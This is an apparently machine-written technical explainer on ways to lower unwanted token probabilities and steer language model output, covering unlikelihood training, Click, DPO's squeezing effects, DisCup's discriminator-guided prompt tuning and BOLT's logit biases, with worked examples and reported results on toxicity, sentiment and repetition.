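The ordinary likelihood loss on a correct next token already penalizes disallowed tokens. It is the sum of two parts: an unlikelihood loss for the disallowed tokens as a group, and a loss that falls as the correct token's share of the allowed tokens' probability rises. If only "fine" and "terrible" were allowed, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and "terrible" was correct, the two parts would be −ln 0.4 = 0.92 and −ln 0.75 = 0.29. Adding an unlikelihood loss therefore strengthens an existing penalty when there is a correct next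 token. Text that the model has written itself has no correct next token, so the unlikelihood loss is the only training signal. This may be one reason why the sequence-level loss of Welleck and colleagues, which is applied to such text, reduced repetition much more than their token-level loss did.

### Where the removed probability goes

Lowering one logit by hand increases the probabilities of all the other tokens by the same factor, as in the four-token example with "dull". An unlikelihood step also raises the other logits, those of likely tokens the most, so the factors differ. A full step of the size calculated above changes the three probabilities as follows.

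| Token | Before | Push | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| awful | 60% | −0.60 | 36% |
| terrible | 30% | +0.45 | 51% |
| fine | 10% | +0.15 | 13% |

The probability of "awful" has fallen by 24 percentage points, but that of "terrible" has risen by 21, so the chance of a negative word has fallen only from 90% to 87%.

If "terrible" is also put on the list, the effect depends on the form of the loss. Welleck and colleagues add up a separate penalty for each unwanted token. The penalty on "terrible" pushes its logit by −0.30, but the penalty on "awful" pushes it by +0.45, for a net push of +0.15. This happens as long as another unwanted token has a probability above 50%. *Structural Automata* applies one penalty to the combined probability of all the unwanted tokens. In the example, this gives −0.6 for "awful", −0.3 for "terrible" and +0.9 for "fine", so both negative words fall from the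 first step.

Li and colleagues' experiment on overused words shows a similar pattern in a trained model. They sorted the vocabulary into four groups by how often people use the words. With the strongest penalty, the most frequent group fell from 49.1% of the chatbot's output to 39.9%, close to the human level of 40%. The next group rose from 28.2% to 33.9%, above the human level of 30%. The rarest words, which the chatbot had underused the most, rose only from 6.8% to 7.3%, against a human level of 10%. Perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

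*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties for its own answers. When a few tokens share nearly all the probability and a negative update penalises one of them, almost all the probability it loses goes to the others in that group rather than to the thousands of improbable tokens.

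The three-word example treats each logit as independent. A real model computes all the logits at a position by comparing one internal vector with each token's stored output vector. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar output vectors, so a change that lowers the logit for "awful" will often lower the one for "terrible" too. Synonyms are therefore less of a problem than the example suggests, but a penalty can also lower the logits of good words that resemble the bad one.

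### Penalising a token and penalising a meaning

In the sentence "You are a complete idiot", only the last word is clearly an insult, but a token-level penalty on the whole sentence also lowers the probability of "You", "are" and "a" in contexts where they are good continuations. Conversely, a sentence can be cruel without containing any word that is offensive by itself. Repetition doesn't raise these difficulties, because a program can identify the exact tokens that repeat.

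Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, moved the penalty to whole texts. Their method, Click, starts by sampling 20 continuations of each opening from the model and labelling them good or bad with a classifier. It then pairs a bad continuation y⁻ with a good one y⁺ and adds the loss

max(0, γ + log P(y⁻) − log P(y⁺))

to the ordinary likelihood loss. P is the probability of the whole continuation, and γ is the margin by which the good one should lead. In the toxicity experiment γ was 20, so the loss becomes zero once the good continuation is e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable as the bad one. That sounds extreme, but the probability of a text is a product over many tokens, and a few words can account for such a factor.

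Zheng and colleagues argue that this gives training more freedom, because the model can meet the margin by changing only the tokens that make the text toxic. The pushes fit this argument. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each token in the bad continuation receives the push −(1 − p) from the log p_u row of the table. Tokens with probability near 1 therefore hardly move, whereas unlikelihood would have pushed them the hardest. The missing lower bound isn't a problem here, because the loss is zero once the margin is met.

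Click pairs each bad continuation with a good one that is less probable, choosing the most probable of these. Good continuations that are already more probable than the bad one don't need the training, and very improbable ones may be clumsy, so training on them could teach the model to write badly. In the Click paper's experiment, pairing each bad continuation with the least probable good one instead raised toxicity from 8.4% to 20.0%.

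That experiment used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke abuse. It measured the probability of at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts. Fine-tuning on non-toxic replies alone gave 45.0%. Adding a token-level unlikelihood penalty on toxic replies gave 45.3%, so the penalty did not reduce this rate. Click reached 8.4%, with a perplexity similar to that of unlikelihood training (6.5 against 6.3).

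The gap between unlikelihood training and Click was much smaller on repetition. When the smallest version of GPT-2 generated text greedily, 65.2% of three-word sequences were repeats after likelihood training, 13.4% after unlikelihood training and 7.4% with Click. The smaller gap is what one would expect if token penalties work well when the fault lies in identifiable tokens and poorly when it lies in the meaning.

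The toxicity result is weaker evidence for sequence-level losses than it appears. Click trained on the model's own replies, a practice that Welleck and colleagues had already found to help with token penalties. The toxicity classifier that labelled Click's training examples also scored the final replies, so Click may have learned some of the classifier's quirks. However, human raters also found Click's replies less toxic than those of competing methods. The failure of token-level unlikelihood does not necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' success in using it against contradictions, because they measured the perplexity of given sentences, which can rise a great deal without much change in what a model writes.

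All of these methods retrain the model's weights. DisCup instead uses unlikelihood training to tune a control prompt. It still penalizes individual tokens, but a discriminator selects and weights them.

### Lowering probabilities in larger models

Most recent work on lowering probabilities concerns other losses. The best studied is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. It increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy of the model. DPO therefore pushes down the rejected answer's probability much as a loss of log p_u would. The push weakens as the gap widens, but a low probability for the rejected answer does not weaken it on its own.

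Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that lowering log p_u directly, where p_u is the probability of the penalised token, can also make answers that were not penalised less probable. They call this the squeezing effect. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and the last is penalised, one full step on log p_u changes their logits by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%, so the middle token loses more than half of its probability. The effect is worst when the penalised token is already improbable and one other token has most of the probability, which is common in pretrained models. An unlikelihood update with the same step size would move the top token from 90% to 90.1% and leave the middle one at 8.9%.

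They confirmed the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probability of nearly every answer they tracked fell, including the preferred ones, while that of the model's most probable tokens rose from −113 to −63. They suggest this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO. Training the model on the rejected answers first, so that they were no longer improbable when the penalty began, also helped.

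Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that training can shift probability to the opposite of what the trainer wanted. They trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single question. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. This happens because training moves the model's internal vector along the difference between the output vectors for "No" and "Never". What the two words share, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes".

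The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favour of a very similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by the researchers' measure, prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, though refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Unlikelihood training normally includes such a loss, which gives it some protection, but the study did not test unlikelihood training.

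Researchers disagree about how far these results extend. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that correct answers lost probability during reinforcement learning with a search tool, slowly at first and then so fast that training collapsed. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) objects that squeezing describes a single update. Over a whole training run that includes positive examples, the probability need not keep moving to the same tokens.

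*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable evidence for penalties. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, attempt 7,500 problems, then trained it only on its wrong answers, using each token's probability as the loss. Accuracy on a single attempt at the test problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 74.1% after training only on correct answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong answers solved 96.9%, the same as before training. The model trained on correct answers solved 91.2%, because rewarding correct answers, unlike penalising wrong ones, had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

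In this loss, the unlikelihood push is multiplied by 1 − p_u, so it weakens when a token's probability is close to 1 or 0. This protects grammar and punctuation in wrong answers. The result also depends on what the model would otherwise have written. The untrained model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, so when a wrong step lost probability, a correct one was often among the alternatives that gained it. In the DExperts tests, by contrast, unsteered GPT-2 never continued the negative openings positively, so the probability taken from one complaint is likely to go to another.

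## How does DisCup train a prompt with a discriminator?

An unlikelihood penalty lowers the probability of a bad word without specifying a replacement, and plain prompt tuning copies whatever the training texts have in common. DisCup, short for "discriminator cooperative unlikelihood prompt-tuning", addresses both problems by changing the prompt's training targets. It uses the training text only as context. The frozen model provides plausible next tokens, and a discriminator's scores determine which of them the prompt is trained to make more likely and which less likely.

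FUDGE and GeDi run an extra model at every step of generation. DisCup uses its discriminator only during training, and the trained prompt then steers generation without it. As far as Zhang and Song know, they were the first to do this. DIRECTOR, another system from 2022, also uses a classifier in training, but builds it into the language model.

### One training step

Zhang and Song first fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 on labelled texts, which gives them the discriminator. They then go through a set of training texts position by position. At position t, with x_<t standing for all the tokens before it, one step runs as follows:

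1. GPT-2 large reads x_<t without any prompt, and the program keeps the k most probable next tokens. These are the candidates, C.
2. The program appends each candidate c to x_<t, and the discriminator estimates the probability d[c] that the resulting fragment has the wanted attribute a.
3. A softmax turns the scores d into weights s, which say how strongly to encourage each candidate. A second softmax turns the scores 1 − d into weights s′, which say how strongly to discourage it.
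4. GPT-2 large reads x_<t again, this time with the prompt P in front, and the program computes a likelihood loss weighted by s and an unlikelihood loss weighted by s′.

In symbols:

d[c] = p_d(a | x_<t, c)

d′[c] = 1 − d[c]

s[c] = exp(d[c]/α) / Σ_{b ∈ C} exp(d[b]/α), and s′[c] in the same way from d′

L_like(t) = −Σ_{c ∈ C} s[c] · log p(c | P, x_<t)

L_unlike(t) = −Σ_{c ∈ C} s′[c] · log(1 − p(c | P, x_<t))

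L = Σ_texts Σ_t [ L_like(t) + L_unlike(t) ]

The temperature α controls how much more weight a higher-scoring candidate gets. If two candidates have scores that differ by Δ, their weights differ by a factor of exp(Δ/α). At α = 0.005, a gap of 0.05 gives a factor of about 22,000, and even a gap of 0.01, which is surely within the discriminator's error, gives a factor of about 7.

The loss includes the actual next token of the training text only if that token is among the candidates, and it doesn't use the sentiment labels. Zhang and Song train both the positive and the negative prompt on all of SST-5, so the positive prompt is also trained to continue the openings of negative reviews.

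They don't adjust the prompt vectors directly. They start from random vectors P′ and pass them through an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward:

P[i] = LSTM(P′[i])

Training updates the LSTM's weights, and the LSTM's outputs serve as the prompt. Zhang and Song say they use the LSTM to make training more stable and the prompt more like natural language, in which neighbouring words depend on one another. They don't test the method without the LSTM.

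| Task | Candidates (k) | Temperature (α) | Prompt vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive sentiment | 70 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Negative sentiment | 110 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Less toxicity | 110 | 0.01 | 10 |

Zhang and Song chose k from six values between 10 and 110 and α from four values between 0.001 and 0.1. They trained each prompt for six passes through the data and kept the version with the best control. They don't mention using a separate set of openings to make that choice, so the reported control scores may be slightly inflated.

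The released code may not match these equations exactly. Lorandi and Belz, who used the original trained prompts, list a beta setting of 0.4, which has no counterpart in the published loss. They also list a "ranking scope" of 50, whereas the paper sets k to 70 or 110. The number of candidates shouldn't matter after training, but the role of beta is unclear.

### "The music sounds"

Zhang and Song illustrate the method with a prompt that should produce positive text, the context "The music sounds", and four candidates. The table adds the weights the equations give if these are the only candidates.

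| Candidate | Model's probability | Score d | s at α = 0.1 | s at α = 0.01 | s′ at α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| great | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| funny | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| that | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| boring | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At α = 0.1, training makes the prompt favour both positive words, with somewhat more weight on "great" than on "funny". At α = 0.01, which is in the range DisCup uses, nearly all the weight goes to "great", even though the discriminator scores "funny" as almost equally positive. Nearly all of the penalty falls on "boring".

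These weights don't depend on the model's own probabilities, which only determine which tokens are candidates. The least likely candidate gets the same weight as the most likely one if the discriminator gives both the same score. Bayes' rule would instead multiply each score by the model's probability for that token. For these four tokens, this would give 39% to "funny", 34% to "that", 24% to "great" and 3% to "boring", which is much closer to the model's original distribution.

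This helps to explain why a longer candidate list improved control but raised perplexity when Zhang and Song varied k. They point out that a longer list is more likely to contain a token with the wanted attribute, but also contains more improbable tokens. The low temperature makes this worse because it puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring candidate, which can easily be a token that fits the context badly when there are 110 candidates.

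The softmax also singles out a best and a worst candidate at every position, even when the differences between candidates don't matter. If four candidates scored 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, all of them would be fine in a positive text, but at α = 0.01 the last would still receive 64% of the penalty.

When generating text with the trained prompt, the program uses a different k and samples from the model's ten most probable tokens, which keeps the text fluent. When Zhang and Song sampled from the top 50 with the positive prompt, perplexity rose from 48.0 to 92.5, while the share of positive texts fell only from 95.0% to 92.7%. Three-word sequences became more varied, with distinct-3 rising from 0.77 to 0.84. DisCup's perplexity therefore depends heavily on a sampling setting that is unrelated to how the prompt was trained.

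### Checking the gradient argument

In an appendix, Zhang and Song argue that their loss always raises the wanted token and lowers the unwanted one. They simplify to one wanted token with probability p_w and one unwanted token with probability p_u, so the loss is −log p_w − log(1 − p_u). This simplification is fair at the low temperatures they use, as the weights for "great" and "boring" show.

The expressions they print as gradients are really gradients with the sign reversed, that is, the directions in which training pushes each logit. Read that way, the first two are correct:

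push on the wanted token: 1 − p_w · (1 − p_u/(1 − p_u))

push on the unwanted token: −2p_u

The third has lost a minus sign. For any other token k it should be

push on token k: −p_k · (1 − p_u/(1 − p_u))

With the minus sign in place, the gradients over the whole vocabulary sum to zero, as they must. The corrected version also matches the paper's next sentence, where the value for other tokens changes from negative to positive as p_u passes 0.5. In the printed formula, it changes from positive to negative. This looks like a typo and doesn't affect the experiments.

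For "The music sounds", the full weighted loss gives these pushes before the prompt has had any effect:

| Candidate | Push at α = 0.1 | Push at α = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great | +0.58 | +0.96 |
| funny | +0.31 | −0.06 |
| that | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| boring | −0.20 | −0.20 |

At the lower temperature, training lowers the probability of "funny", even though the discriminator gave it a score of 0.92. Half of the downward push on "boring" comes from the likelihood loss, which raises the probability of "great" by lowering that of every token it doesn't favour. The other half comes from the unlikelihood loss.

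The method therefore already works without the penalty. In Zhang and Song's tests, adding the penalty raised control by about 3 percentage points on neutral openings and by 8 to 15 points on openings that leaned towards the opposite sentiment. The formula predicts such a difference because the push −2p_u grows with the probability of the unwanted token, and negative words are more probable after a negative opening. DisCup also avoids the main weakness of using an unlikelihood loss on its own, because the likelihood loss specifies where the removed probability should go.

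Even with the sign restored, the argument has a more basic gap, because it assumes that training can move each logit freely. DisCup trains only one short prompt, and the same ten vectors have to influence the next token after "The music sounds", "Doctors there treat" and every other context. A thousand texts of twenty tokens contain 20,000 positions, each with its own token to favour and token to penalise, while the prompt has 12,800 numbers. A change that raises "great" in one context may lower it in another. Training reduces the loss summed over all positions, so the loss can rise at some positions while the total falls. The appendix shows which logit changes would reduce the loss in each context, but only experiments can show how much of that change a prompt can produce.

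### Why the film words disappear

Zhang and Song trained DisCup's prompts on the same film reviews as the plain prompts, but the ten film words appeared in only 3.2% of DisCup's positive texts and 3.0% of its negative ones.

The unlikelihood loss contributes little to this drop. Without it, the rates were 3.9% and 3.5%, compared with 69.6% and 56.6% for plain prompt tuning, so almost the entire drop comes from changing the candidates and their weights. After the words "a charming", GPT-2 may well propose "film", but it will also propose "little", "man" and "town". The discriminator is unlikely to score "film" as much more positive than the rest, so training doesn't consistently reward "film", whereas plain prompt tuning rewarded it each time a reviewer had used the word.

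For example, given the opening "Visit GoldAnswers for help moving to", GPT-2 with the plain negative prompt continued with "Office Space", the title of a comedy film. With DisCup's negative prompt, it continued with "Office 365 for less". In the small human evaluation, DisCup's texts also fitted their openings best of the four systems, scoring 7.1 out of 10.

Zhang and Song also tested DisCup with random texts from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, in place of the reviews. A thousand unlabelled texts gave competitive results, and more than five thousand gave the best. This makes DisCup easier to apply than plain prompt tuning, which needs examples that have the attribute. But the discriminator still needs labelled texts for its training, which Zhang and Song assume has been done beforehand. The openings in their sentiment tests also came from OpenWebText, so the result doesn't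 show that any collection of texts would work.

### A sentence classifier that reads fragments

To steer generation, the discriminator has to predict from unfinished text, such as "The music sounds that", whether the finished text is likely to be positive. A classifier trained on complete sentences hasn't been trained to do this. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language, calls this a very different task from ordinary classification and concludes that ready-made classifiers are unsuitable.

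Yang and Klein addressed the problem in FUDGE by cutting each training text at every possible point and labelling each piece with the attribute of the whole text. A fragment such as "The food was not" then appears with both labels, roughly as often as each outcome occurs, so the classifier learns to give it an intermediate score. Weng and colleagues point out that the ability to look ahead is still hard to train reliably.

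Zhang and Song describe only an ordinary classifier trained on labelled data. They contrast it with FUDGE's "future discriminator" and replace that discriminator with it in their experiments. Their FUDGE baseline therefore combines FUDGE's generation procedure with DisCup's classifier, so its perplexity of 229 is weak evidence about Yang and Klein's own system. The baseline also sampled from 70 tokens rather than 10, which would by itself raise perplexity considerably.

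A classifier of this sort may reward words that change the score of a fragment immediately, whatever comes next. Zhang and Song's printed samples hint at this. All seven negative continuations from DisCup contain a negation, such as "no", "not" or "never", compared with two of the seven from plain prompt tuning. One of DisCup's includes the ungrammatical phrase "Not only cannot you move". Seven examples picked to illustrate film words can't establish a pattern, but counting the negations in all the generated texts would be a simple test. If the pattern held, DisCup would have replaced one accidental habit with another, learned from the discriminator.

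### What it costs, and how far it reaches

Most of the computation happens during training. With k set to 70, the discriminator has to score 1,400 fragments for a twenty-token review, whereas plain prompt tuning needs no discriminator. Zhang and Song used a single graphics card but report no training times. GPT-2 large and the discriminator stay fixed during prompt training, so a program could compute the candidates and scores once and reuse them in all six passes.

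Using the prompt adds little time to generation. DisCup took 0.94 seconds to generate twenty tokens, about 20% longer than the 0.78 seconds unsteered GPT-2 large took. GeDi took 1.86 seconds, DExperts 2.54 and PPLM 37.39. Lorandi and Belz measured about half a second per text for DisCup on their own hardware.

A prompt of ten vectors, each made up of 1,280 four-byte numbers, needs about 51 kilobytes of storage. Lorandi and Belz report that each of the two sentiment prompts Zhang and Song released takes up roughly 0.9 gigabytes, over 17,000 times as much. The files presumably also contain the LSTM and other parts needed only for training. After training, one could compute the prompt vectors once and discard the rest.

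Zhang and Song also tried prompts of 4 to 16 vectors. About ten were enough, and longer prompts did worse, which they attributed to harder optimisation. They ran this test with 30 candidates rather than the 70 or 110 used in the main experiments, so the best length for the final settings might differ slightly.

The DisCup paper names two limitations. The first is that the candidates come from the frozen model, so a poor model will propose awkward tokens and the prompt will learn to produce them. For the same reason, the prompt gets no direct encouragement towards tokens outside the candidate list, and when every candidate is negative, the loss rewards the least negative one. The second is that DisCup handles broad attributes such as sentiment but isn't easy to apply to tasks that demand particular content, such as turning a table into text. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting*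 (2024) also criticises trained prefixes in general because they stay fixed after training, so every new setting needs a new prefix.

### Scoring the finished text instead

Another way to train a prompt with a discriminator is to score text after the model has written it. Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Plug and Play with Prompts*, using GPT-2 large as the generator and the smallest GPT-2 as the discriminator, as DisCup does. They neither cite DisCup nor test against it, so their method is better seen as a parallel attempt than as a successor.

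The difficulty is that picking a token breaks the chain of calculation. If a slight change in the prompt leaves the same token on top, the text stays the same and the gradient is zero. Ajwani and colleagues get round this with a softmax at low temperature. With o for the logits at one step and τ for a small number,

v_i = exp(o_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(o_j/τ)

The vector v has an entry close to 1 for the top token and entries close to 0 for all others. The program multiplies v by the model's embedding table, which gives nearly the top token's embedding, and feeds the result back to the model as the next input. Unlike a discrete choice of token, v changes slightly when the logits do. The program also multiplies v by the discriminator's embedding table, so the two models must share a vocabulary. The discriminator then takes the opening and the whole continuation as input, and the gradient of its loss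 passes back through every generated token to the prompt.

This avoids scoring fragments, but it also lets the prompt produce nonsense that scores well with the discriminator, whereas DisCup can only promote tokens that are already plausible under the frozen model. Ajwani and colleagues report that prompts soon learned to produce such nonsense, so they add a fluency loss with a weight of 0.15, which measures how far the model's predictions with the prompt depart from its predictions without it.

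The training data for each task are only 480 opening phrases written by GPT-4, with no example continuations. The table gives the share of texts that an external classifier judged to have the desired style.

| Training data for the discriminator | No prompt | Discriminator loss only | Both losses | Both, best of three | GeDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 29% | 35% | 61% | 93% | 70% |
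| Yelp (sentiment) | 40% | 42% | 57% | 92% | 60% |
| GYAFC (formality) | 20% | 77% | 82% | 89% | 76% |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 24% | 45% | 59% | 79% | 80% |

The discriminator loss alone had almost no effect on sentiment that an outside classifier could detect, and perplexity was between 60 and 97 across the four tasks. Adding the fluency loss lowered perplexity to between 21 and 26 and also improved control. This is good evidence that a discriminator needs a constraint, such as a second loss or a list of plausible candidates.

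The "best of three" column is harder to accept. Ajwani and colleagues generated three continuations and kept the best one by perplexity and diversity. Neither measures sentiment, yet the share of correct texts on SST-5 jumped from 61% to 93%. If each continuation has a 61% chance of being correct, at least one of three will be correct about 94% of the time, so 93% is roughly what one would expect if they had chosen by sentiment score. They don't explain the jump. On single continuations, GeDi did better on three of the four tasks, though with much higher perplexity. Each test had only 64 openings, so the gap on Yelp could easily be due to chance.

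Ten prompt vectors were enough for DisCup, but Ajwani and colleagues got their best results with 30. When they trained on 4,800 more general openings, control kept improving as they went from 25 vectors to 150. DisCup's result probably holds for its own loss and data rather than for prompts in general.

Ajwani and colleagues also view borrowed style differently from Zhang and Song. With a discriminator trained on Yelp reviews, their prompt led the model to continue "The old lady at the cafe" as a rude review of the woman, which they present as greater fidelity to the discriminator's training data. By Zhang and Song's standard it would count as a fault, much like the film words. Ajwani and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, so their results don't show whether training through a discriminator keeps a prompt from picking up a dataset's subject matter, or whether DisCup's list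 of candidates does.

*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses prompt tuning for a different purpose, to make a frozen model grade dialogue more as human annotators do. It trains a separate prompt for each combination of model and rating criterion. Each prompt starts from the embeddings of a written text, whereas DisCup starts from random vectors, and the prompted model does the judging itself.

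## How does BOLT steer a text by tuning biases on the logits?

BOLT (Biases Over LogiTs) optimises during generation, whereas DisCup optimises in advance and then generates each text once. BOLT generates a complete draft, scores it, adjusts a set of biases on the logits and generates the draft again. After at most eight drafts, it returns the best one and discards the biases.

### From the first draft to the last

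Suppose the opening is "The chicken" and the text should be positive. One run goes as follows:

1. The program gives each position in the coming text its own vector of biases, with random values close to zero.
2. GPT-2 large continues the opening greedily. At each position, the program adds the biases to the model's logits and picks the token with the highest sum.
3. An energy function scores the whole draft, with a lower score for a better text.
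4. The program estimates how a small change in each bias would affect the energy, and moves the biases a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, and after eight drafts it returns the one with the lowest energy.

The program keeps track of every draft because the eighth may not be the best. It can also stop early. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues, who developed BOLT, stop once their classifier's estimated probability that the draft is toxic falls below 0.01. For keywords that indicate a topic, they stop when one keyword appears. In a harder test, the draft must contain every keyword in a given set, and they allow up to 100 drafts.

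BOLT differs from COLD and MuCoLa mainly in that it writes each draft from left to right, while they adjust all positions of a text at once. If BOLT's biases turn "dry" into "delicious", GPT-2 chooses every later word with "delicious" already in the text, so the rest of the sentence can adapt. Liu and colleagues attribute BOLT's fluency and the small number of drafts it needs to this. They also lower the logits of tokens already in the text, because greedy generation tends to repeat itself.

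### A bias that changes the next word

At position t of a text of L tokens, the program computes

y_t = y_t^LM + w_t · y_t^b, with w_t = 1 − t/L

where y_t^LM is the model's vector of logits, y_t^b is the vector of biases for that position, and w_t is a weight that falls steadily to zero.

Suppose L is 20 and the draft so far is "The chicken in this place was". GPT-2 has added four tokens to the opening, so the next token is the fifth and its weight is 0.75. The logits and biases below are invented.

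| Candidate | Model's logit | Bias | Bias × 0.75 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dry | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.45 | 2.55 |
| cooked | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| delicious | 2.2 | +0.8 | +0.60 | 2.80 |

GPT-2 would write "dry" without the biases, but with them it writes "delicious". At position 16 the weight is only 0.2, so the same biases would give 2.88 for "dry" and 2.36 for "delicious", and GPT-2 would still write "dry".

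The weight falls because early changes already affect everything that follows, and strong biases at later positions would add to that effect. Liu and colleagues compared four schedules on sentiment. Falling weights, constant weights and weights tuned along with the biases gave nearly the same control, but falling weights gave the lowest perplexity of the three (7.4, against 8.9 and 9.3). Rising weights gave an even lower perplexity of 4.8, but control dropped from about 80% to 72%.

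GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a full set of biases for twenty positions would contain about a million numbers. Liu and colleagues instead tune a vector h^b of 1,280 numbers at each position, which the model's own output layer turns into 50,257 biases. Twenty positions then need 25,600 numbers, twice as many as a DisCup prompt of ten vectors.

This saves memory but limits which biases are possible. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar output vectors, so raising "delicious" will usually raise "tasty" too. For a goal such as positive sentiment, this is probably an advantage, since the program doesn't have to find each pleasant word separately. It could be a drawback when the goal is to produce one exact keyword.

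### A gradient through a hard choice

Step 4 has the same problem that Ajwani and colleagues had when they trained a prompt on finished texts. Picking the top token is a discrete choice, so a small change in the biases usually leaves the text unchanged, and the gradient is zero. In the example, "dry" leads "delicious" by 0.8 before any biases are added, and biases that close only half of that gap don't change the energy.

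BOLT gets around this with the straight-through estimator, which uses one calculation to write the text and another to compute the gradient. In the forward pass, the program picks a token and represents it as a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for each of the others. In the backward pass, it treats this vector as if it had varied smoothly with the logits. Many versions use a softmax as the smooth substitute. For example, *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the top token in the forward pass and a softmax in the backward pass. The line of code in the BOLT paper is cruder, because it passes the gradient to the raw logits unchanged.

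The difference matters for improbable tokens. Suppose the derivative of the energy is −0.8 for "delicious" and +0.5 for "dry", so a little more "delicious" would lower the energy and a little more "dry" would raise it. BOLT uses these derivatives unchanged. A softmax would roughly multiply them by the tokens' probabilities, which gives −0.19 and +0.21 if the three candidates are the only ones. With a softmax, a token with a probability of one in a million would get almost no gradient, but BOLT gives it the full gradient. Such a token normally stays out of the text because its logit is so far below the highest one.

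The estimator is an approximation for two reasons. First, the derivative describes what would happen if the input contained slightly more of one token and slightly less of another, but the program can only replace a whole word, such as "dry" with "delicious", and the effect of that may be quite different. Second, the energy stays flat while the biases build up and then jumps when a token flips, because GPT-2 may then rewrite the rest of the sentence. A step that the gradient favours can therefore do nothing or make the text worse. Keeping the best draft protects against steps that make the text worse, but not against steps that do nothing.

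The gradient has to pass through the classifier, which must accept the same vectors as GPT-2. Liu and colleagues' classifiers are based on RoBERTa, which divides text into different tokens than GPT-2 does. They therefore replaced RoBERTa's embedding table with that of GPT-2 large before training the classifiers on Yelp reviews for sentiment and on the Jigsaw comments for toxicity.

### What the energy rewards

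For sentiment and toxicity, the energy is minus the probability that a classifier gives to the wanted attribute c:

E_soft = −p(c | text)

For keywords there is no classifier. The energy is minus a smooth version of BLEU, a measure of the overlap between two texts, applied to the draft and the list of keywords:

E_hard = −diff-BLEU(text, keywords)

Either energy could be low for an unreadable text, so Liu and colleagues add a term for fluency:

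E_fluent = −Σ_t p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The probabilities come from GPT-2 large without any biases. The total is E_soft + 0.1 · E_fluent or E_hard + 0.1 · E_fluent. The weight of 0.1 was chosen after trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The fluency term as printed adds up probabilities, whereas perplexity uses their logarithms, so a single absurd word barely raises the energy. If a token's probability drops from 10% to 0.01%, the total energy rises by only 0.01. The sum also grows with length, so the same weight of 0.1 makes fluency count for more in a longer text. The weighted term can reach −2 over twenty tokens and −5 over fifty, while the classifier's term never goes below −1.

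This can change which draft BOLT returns. Suppose one draft of twenty tokens has a 95% chance of being positive and an average token probability of 0.35, while another of the same length has a 60% chance and an average of 0.55. Their energies are −0.95 − 0.70 = −1.65 and −0.60 − 1.10 = −1.70, so BOLT would return the second draft, even though it is less likely to be positive.

The software may not work this way. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, ran the released code and describe its sentiment term as the logarithm of the classifier's probability. With −log p in place of −p, the two energies become −0.65 and −0.59, and the more positive draft scores better. The logarithm's slope with respect to p is also much steeper when a draft is far from the goal, 100 times as steep at a probability of 1%. Anyone who reimplements BOLT from the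 paper's formulas may therefore get a system that behaves differently from the one Liu and colleagues tested.

### A new search for every text

BOLT learns nothing that carries over to the next text. Its 25,600 values fit one continuation of one opening, so the hundredth positive sentence takes as much computation as the first. DisCup's 12,800 prompt values are learned from thousands of training positions and work for any opening.

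In exchange, BOLT can take on a new constraint at once, provided that someone can write it as an energy with a usable gradient. A new list of keywords requires no training at all. A new attribute requires a classifier with GPT-2's vocabulary, but not a new prompt, and a user can combine several energies by adding them up. (The same freedom allows misuse. Liu and colleagues warn that tuning the biases to raise the toxicity score would produce harmful text.)

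BOLT also avoids DisCup's problem with fragments, because its classifier always scores a complete draft. But users can't read the text as the model writes it, because any word may change in the next draft.

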